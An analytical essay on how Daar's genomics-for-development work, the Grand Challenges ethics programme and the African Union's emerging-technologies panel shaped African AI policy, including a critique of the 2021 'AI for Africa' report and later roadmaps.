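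The vaccine has since been used outside Cuba. *Cuban Meningococcal Vaccine VA-MENGOC-BC*, a review of its first 30 years, reports more than 60 million doses in Latin America. In countries where other strains circulated, its estimated effectiveness ranged from 55% to 98% in children up to age four and 73% to 100% in older children. Its effectiveness in the youngest children is less certain than these figures suggest, since researchers who studied its use in São Paulo around 1990 found no clear protection in children under two.

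This example supports the argument for capacity better than the argument for genomics. Cuba introduced the vaccine ten years before anyone sequenced a whole bacterial genome. Italian researchers used the genome of group B meningococcus to find new vaccine candidates in 2000, and the resulting vaccine reached the European market in 2013. Cuba's success would also be hard to copy, because the state ran the laboratories, factories and clinics.

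The JCB studied seven countries that had already had some success, so its findings can't show how often other governments took similar steps and failed. Singer acknowledged in Muscat that no single model guarantees success.

### The global genomics initiative

Few poor countries could do alone what China or Cuba had done. Acharya and colleagues therefore proposed a Global Genomics Initiative, a network of industry leaders, academics, government officials, voluntary organisations and concerned citizens, with strong representation from developing countries. It would help countries exchange knowledge and form partnerships, and seek a balance between treating genomic knowledge as a public good and using it commercially. It could also spread good practices, such as the target Canada's prime minister set in 2004 of devoting 5% of the country's research spending to the problems of developing countries,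 up from less than 1%.

Langlois explains that the group first proposed a global commission, but came to prefer a network because it thought commissions were too unwieldy. It also thought that treaties took too long to negotiate and that countries did not follow them closely, while groups such as the G8 shut out most countries and everyone outside government. The network model came from Jean-François Rischard, a World Bank vice-president. In his design, a network would take about a year to set up and another two or three to write standards by rough consensus. It would then rate governments and companies on whether they complied. It would have no legal power, so it would have to rely on their concern for their reputations.

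Langlois doubted that such a network would be legitimate. Nobody would have authorised it to coordinate existing organisations, and members with more resources tend to have more power in networks, which favours those from rich countries. Rischard wanted to consult citizens through online polls, but the Nairobi forum had failed even among professionals. The Toronto group had anticipated the general concern about legitimacy, arguing that strong leadership and broad membership would make the network legitimate if it could find champions in government, industry and civil society, but this argument leaves open who would choose the leaders.

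Langlois also found it strange that the group ignored UNESCO's declarations on human genetics, which already called for rich and poor countries to share knowledge. But her observations of UNESCO's talks on a bioethics declaration in January 2005 partly support the group's low opinion of formal negotiations. The negotiators could agree only on uncontroversial points. The United States delegate had several aides, while the delegates from Uganda, Malawi and Ghana had none and missed a sizeable part of the sessions. A network might not have solved this, since it would have drawn on the same few overstretched people. The initiative seems never to have become a working institution, and Daar and colleagues do not mention it in their 2007 comparison of the courses.

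### Community engagement in Grand Challenges

The group did its most sustained work on involving the public through Grand Challenges in Global Health. In November 2005 the Gates Foundation gave Singer, Daar and their colleagues a grant to run an ethical, social and cultural programme for the initiative's 44 research projects. They had in mind the recent failure of trials in Cambodia, Cameroon and Nigeria of tenofovir, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent HIV infection. Protests by civil society organisations had helped to end the trials. Singer and colleagues note that this pressure influenced the Cambodian prime minister's decision to suspend the trial there.

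The programme combined research with an advisory service, which worked with 24 of the projects in its first year. In one case, scientists wanted to run cage tests of mosquitoes genetically modified to control dengue, and had to choose between sites in Thailand, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and Mexico. The advisers visited Mexico and Trinidad to assess regulation and the prospects for working with local people over the long term, and gave the scientists a set of criteria. The scientists chose Tapachula, in southern Mexico. According to Singer and colleagues, the advisers started planning how to engage the community there only after the site was chosen.

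The advisers wanted to work more closely with scientists than the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project had done. James Watson, who started that programme, said of it, "It kept us from being attacked." Singer and colleagues insisted that they were not there to provide ethical cover. But their aim was to help projects reach their milestones, and the foundation that paid for the projects also funded the advisers. They were therefore better placed to improve a project than to argue that it should stop.

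In a companion paper led by Paulina Tindana, Singer and colleagues define community engagement as collaborating with relevant partners "who share common goals and interests". They add that this goes beyond participation and involves sharing power. The definition fits a village that wants a vaccine trial but is unsure about the terms. It is less clear how it applies to people who don't want a trial at all, such as some of the tenofovir protesters.

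The paper's South African example is CAPRISA, an AIDS research institute in Durban. In the rural area of Vulindlela, it had a community advisory committee and held monthly meetings with local groups that advised on recruitment, cultural concerns and how to explain studies in Zulu. Researchers also reported their results at these meetings. Many residents credited the institute with making it possible to discuss HIV openly. These reports are encouraging, but CAPRISA was still measuring the effects, and one of the paper's authors worked there. The paper acknowledges that there had been few systematic attempts to find out whether community engagement works.

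### How far this involved the public

In a paper led by Kathryn Berndtson, Singer and colleagues from the same group define public engagement as giving people trustworthy information on policy, asking for their views, and using those views in decisions. The genomics courses informed and consulted officials, scientists, executives and journalists, which is useful for building capacity. But they were not public engagement by this definition, because these people had no mandate to speak for anyone else.

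The courses' recommendations did not always include public input either. The Indian course's recommendation was for broad-based input into policy, and the Hong Kong course's was for governments to seek feedback and use it. The Latin American course's was only that the population should be "informed and educated". The 2007 comparison lists no African recommendation under ethics, society and culture, although the Nairobi participants had discussed public engagement as part of building capacity.

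The ethics programme consulted a similar group. It first asked 168 Grand Challenges scientists and programme officers to identify ethical, social and cultural issues, and then showed their list to 70 experts from developing countries, 21% of whom were women. Berndtson and her co-authors accept that this sample was small and highly educated, but argue that its experience added a great deal. There is some evidence for this in the changes the experts made. They added gender and corruption to the list, as well as access to treatment, which the first group had not listed as a separate issue even though its members worked on diseases of the poor. They also broadened a narrow item on costs and benefits into a concern about whether poor people could afford the technologies.

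The programme was testing WaterEngage, a website for the wider public about water problems and the technologies that might solve them, and was planning another about malaria. This was an odd choice for a group that had learned in Nairobi that few Africans, even professionals, could get online. One of the experts, the Kenyan scientist Florence Wambugu, recommended radio, newspapers and television, and said that reaching the grassroots sometimes meant going through schools and churches.

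The closest thing to public engagement in these papers came from Ghana. In 1994 the Navrongo Health Research Centre began an experiment in rural health care in northern Ghana and consulted chiefs and residents on its design. The centre used durbars, traditional gatherings where chiefs, elders and other residents could question researchers about a proposed study and later hear the results. Ghana later made this kind of community consultation part of a national health policy.

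## What the African Union's panel carried over to artificial intelligence

In December 2016 Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who then chaired the African Union Commission, appointed ten experts to the panel that became known as APET. Daar was a founding member, according to AfriAlliance's *AU Commission appoints High Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2017). The first co-chairs were Yaye Kène Gassama, a former research minister of Senegal, and Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation policy at Harvard. The panel advises the Union and its member states on how to use new technologies for economic development. The Commission and AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency, jointly run the panel's secretariat.

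### How the panel chooses technologies and gives advice

The panel started with a survey of emerging technologies and settled on ten priorities, which AUDA-NEPAD lists as gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), microgrids, drones for farming, next-generation medicine, artificial intelligence, urban agriculture, gene editing, 3D printing, next-generation batteries and water purification. The list looks like the JCB's 2002 top ten, widened beyond health. But the agency's account doesn't include the number of respondents, criteria or scores, so outsiders can't check the choice as they can the 2002 ranking.

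The panel then reports on one technology at a time. The secretariat helps with the research and writing, but the panel reaches its own conclusions. Each report goes to the chair of the Commission, who passes it to the summit of heads of state. The first three reports covered farm drones, microgrids and gene drives against malaria. The heads of state endorsed the reports' recommendations in January 2018, just 13 months after the panel was appointed. A single government can also ask the panel for advice if the issue affects regional cooperation.

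APET also runs the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogues, which teach senior officials how to assess new technologies. Like the JCB's genomics courses, they train people who already influence policy, and they are not a way of consulting the public.

### The 2021 report and its four conditions

The panel's main statement on AI is AUDA-NEPAD's *AI for Africa*, published in August 2021. It argues that African countries need AI to meet the aims of Agenda 2063, the Union's 50-year development plan, and includes a table that pairs the plan's 20 goals with possible uses of AI. Some of these uses are concrete, such as software that a team at Mbarara University in Uganda was developing to find signs of cervical cancer in images of smear tests. But the same lines about corruption and cyber threats appear beside five different goals, and two goals have no entry.

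Nobody seems to have checked the report's text carefully. The published table still contains an editor's remark, "The number order on this table does not make sense". The report also gives AI's potential contribution to the world economy by 2030 as $115.7 trillion, or 14%, but the consultancy PwC estimated $15.7 trillion.

The panel proposes a needs assessment with four conditions for deciding which uses of AI to pursue. Under the first, the "trigger" condition, a country identifies a development need and then looks for AI innovations that address it, bearing in mind that an innovation can change how people see the problem. The technology should also have a significant potential impact, be feasible with the resources available, and carry manageable risks in its development and adoption. The table below compares these conditions with the six criteria from 2002.

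| 2002 criterion | 2021 condition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on health | Impact | Close match, but no longer limited to health |
| Burden: addresses the most pressing health needs | Trigger | Partial match. Both refer to needs, but the trigger does not require the need to be among the most pressing |
| Feasibility within five to ten years | Feasibility with available resources | Partial match. The time limit has gone |
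| Appropriateness: affordable, robust, adaptable, acceptable | None | Missing as a condition, though the panel wants AI adapted to African conditions |
| Knowledge gap: creates new knowledge | None | Missing |
| Indirect benefits | None | Missing |
| None | Risks | New |

The most important difference is probably the loss of the appropriateness criterion. Feasibility partly covers cost, but none of the four conditions clearly covers whether people would accept a system or whether it would keep working in a rural clinic. The risk condition, however, is a useful addition, because the 2002 scientists ranked genetically modified crops without any criterion for possible harm.

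The 2021 method shares a weakness with the 2002 study. It compares uses of AI only with each other, so it can't show a finance ministry whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The panel recognised the problem in a later chapter, where it wrote that Africa must first improve access to the internet and electricity. By its figures, more than 630 million Africans lacked reliable electricity. The panel didn't score any of the uses in its table against the four conditions, so the assessment remained a proposal.

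### Principles, rules and targets

The panel sets out five guiding principles:

- **Development and transfer:** a country that imports AI technology also needs the science behind it, because a system built for one setting may fail in another.
- **African solutions to African problems:** countries may borrow ideas from elsewhere but must adapt them.
- **Diversity:** the Union handles what is common to the whole continent, and each country handles the rest.
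- **Social management:** governments should manage AI's side effects as well as its benefits.
- **AI for the good of all:** AI should be fair, intelligible and respectful of privacy, and should never have autonomous power to hurt or deceive people.

Following its second principle, the panel rejects what it calls the "copy-and-paste" of AI policy made in the North. It notes that the European Union based its own approach on European rights and values, and argues that Africa should do the same. The argument is reasonable, but the panel follows it unevenly. It takes the content of its fifth principle largely from a 2018 report by a British House of Lords committee, with little sign of adaptation.

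The panel thinks most sectors don't need their own AI rules, but that politics, warfare and healthcare do, because AI's power and potential for harm are greater there. It wants tight restrictions on deepfakes, especially in politics, and wants African countries to join a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. For healthcare, it proposes a framework for the whole Union that builds on work by the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union.

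The panel's most useful technical recommendation is to test AI systems separately on every population group they are meant to serve, and on combinations of those groups, such as older women of a particular ethnicity. Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure in one group. If a diagnostic system is right for only 60% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, but for 99% of other patients, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 groups, each of which needs enough test cases, and the panel notes that labelled data are scarce.

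The panel suggests ambitious targets for skills: 400 new African doctorates in AI, data science and related fields within five years, a centre of excellence in every country by 2030, and 50 million young people with AI and other digital skills by 2063. It also wants at least 30 countries to have AI policies within five years. But it doesn't say who would pay for the doctorates. Nor does it say who would count them or give a starting figure, so it would be hard to tell whether the doctorate target had been met when the five years ended in 2026.

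The panel applies Daar's equity argument within countries as well as between them. It warns that without affordable power and communications, only "a few privileged elites" will benefit from AI.

### How much of this came from Daar

Daar shares formal credit for the report because the panel is listed as an author and he had belonged to it from the start. Juma is also a personal link. He founded the African Centre for Technology Studies, which co-hosted the Nairobi course, and later helped lead the United Nations task force for which Daar's group wrote a report on genomics. But he died in December 2017, more than three years before the AI report came out, and his connection to both circles does not show that he carried a method from one to the other.

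The closest parallel in content is the first guiding principle. Acharya, Daar and colleagues argued in 2004 that technology transfer would not last without the transfer of the underlying science, and the panel says nearly the same about AI. The physicist Abdus Salam, who spent much of his career promoting science in poor countries, had already made this argument in the 1980s. African governments had also recommended, in their Lagos Plan of Action of 1980, that each country spend 1% of its national income on science and technology.

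The evidence against direct influence is more specific. *AI for Africa* names a research and drafting team of 19 people, mostly African academics and agency staff, and Daar is not among them. None of the 99 entries in its bibliography is by him. The panel credits the needs assessment to a 2018 "canvas" for judging new technologies by Srinath Perera, a software architect, not to the Toronto criteria. Impact and feasibility appear in both lists, but almost any method of technology assessment would include them.

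It seems most likely that Daar helped oversee a report that suited his views but that other people conceived and wrote. This would not be surprising, because most of the panel's members were life scientists and had to rely on others for expertise in AI. If his earlier work influenced APET at all, it more plausibly did so through the survey that produced the panel's ten priorities, though the agency doesn't credit him there either.

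The report attributes no passage to Daar individually and quotes nothing he said about AI. It is therefore evidence of what the panel as a whole was willing to publish, but a poor guide to his own views on topics such as autonomous weapons or extinction risk.

### General AI and extinction risk

The 2021 report is inconsistent about the largest risks. One section covers artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can. It cites Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among those who took the risk to human existence seriously, and describes the "control problem" of keeping a self-improving system friendly. It also gives the sceptics' case, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about this risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In polls it reports from 2012 and 2013, the median expert expected an even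 chance of general AI between 2040 and 2050.

Elsewhere the panel is much more dismissive of the idea that AI gravely endangers humanity. The executive summary treats it as one of several "misperceptions", and another chapter calls doomsday scenarios fictional. Yet that chapter urges governments to adopt policies soon, because breakthroughs are hard to predict. The panel considers unemployment and inequality the greatest dangers in the short to medium term.

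These passages are now mainly of historical interest. The panel was describing the field as of March 2020, when general AI was speculative. By December 2026 the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress on reasoning tests has also been fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced one in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Some people in the industry also take the risk of human extinction seriously. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade, though he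 judged current models low-risk. A government that relied on the 2021 summary today would be badly informed about this debate.

### From the report to a continental strategy

APET originally expected to write the African Union's AI strategy. AUDA-NEPAD's *A New Dawn* (2023) reported that the panel was developing the strategy and had been consulting AI experts about it since 2021. By February 2024 the panel had a draft roadmap for 2024 to 2033, which AUDA-NEPAD presented only as a contribution to a continental strategy. The agency also issued a white paper on regulation and responsible adoption. In July 2024 the Union's Executive Council endorsed a separate Continental AI Strategy, which the Commission had prepared.

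The panel's final roadmap followed in February 2025 and covers a shorter period, from 2025 to 2030. AUDA-NEPAD describes it as a complement to the Continental AI Strategy that turns policy into practical steps, although one of its opening pages still refers to it as "this Continental Strategy". The summary groups the work under five pillars: skills, infrastructure and data, regulation and deployment, partnerships and investment, and governance and monitoring. Countries are to set up regulators and pilot projects by 2027, then expand AI across the main sectors of their economies by 2030. The roadmap also proposes a public continental dashboard to track each country's progress.

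There is little sign that the Union had carried out the panel's larger proposals by early 2025. In 2021 the panel asked the Union to establish an African institute for AI and a fund for start-ups. The 2024 draft again proposed a continental research institute, and the 2025 roadmap again called for an investment fund, which suggests that neither existed yet. The roadmap also lists familiar obstacles, including shortages of computing power, trained people and money.

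National policy has moved faster. Rwanda adopted an AI policy in 2023, and Kenya published a national strategy in 2025. It is hard to credit APET with these policies, since governments around the world were writing them too, and some African governments had started before the panel reported. Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, which the panel evidently overlooked when it wrote in 2021 that no African country had one.

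The panel's membership has changed little. The 2025 roadmap still lists Gassama as chair, with nine other members, including Daar. AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New Members* (2022) announced that the chair of the Commission had appointed two new experts in April 2022. They were probably Abubakar Sambo, a Nigerian energy engineer, and William Wasswa, a Ugandan biomedical engineer, because both appear in later lists but not among the members in 2021. Wasswa had been on the drafting team for the AI report, so the panel now has a member who works directly on AI.

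### Whose ethics, and whose future

Many scholars complain that Western ideas dominate the ethics of AI, and some call this "ethical colonialism". Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, examines two possible remedies: the new African governance initiatives, and Ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought in which people become fully human through their relations with others. The 2021 report shows why neither is a simple answer. The panel appeals repeatedly to African values, and its principle of social management refers to a "social world view, based on human beings", which sounds like Ubuntu. But the panel doesn't explain what this view would require of an AI developer beyond what the House of Lords principles already do.

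In *AI “Ethics Shopping” and “Governance Shrinking” in Africa*, Nkwo and Adamu suggest that African governments and Western-led companies may be engaged in "ethics shopping", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for picking whichever principles suit what an organisation already does. Nkwo and Adamu argue that this weakens governance. Part of their criticism applies to the panel's report, because it also draws on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and mentions a set from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The report's proposals on weapons, deepfakes and testing are harder to dismiss in this way, because they would restrict what governments and companies can do.

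Yousif Hassan raises a more fundamental objection in the University of Cape Town's *Artificial Intelligence and Development in Africa* (2024). He criticises a "deficit model", which attributes Africa's development problems to a lack of things such as skills, data and technology. In his view, this model invites outside solutions and distracts from the question of who decides what AI is for. He thinks the African Union aims its vision at foreign donors and investors and treats data as private property to exploit commercially. He contrasts this with civil society groups and local AI communities that want collective ownership of AI infrastructure and treat data as a shared resource.

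This criticism applies to Daar's approach as well as APET's, because the "genomics divide" and the emphasis on capacity both start from what poor countries lack. The criticism is only partly fair to the panel, because the shortages are real and the panel proposes open public data and complains that foreign companies lead and fund most of Africa's notable AI projects. But the panel also wants to encourage businesses around the world to outsource their AI work to Africa, which is closer to the vision Hassan rejects.

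One of the panel's own examples supports him. The panel reports that, for the second year running, Canada refused visas to more than half of the African researchers who had applied to present their work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers already had the skills that the panel's targets are meant to create, so training 400 more would not have solved the visa problem.
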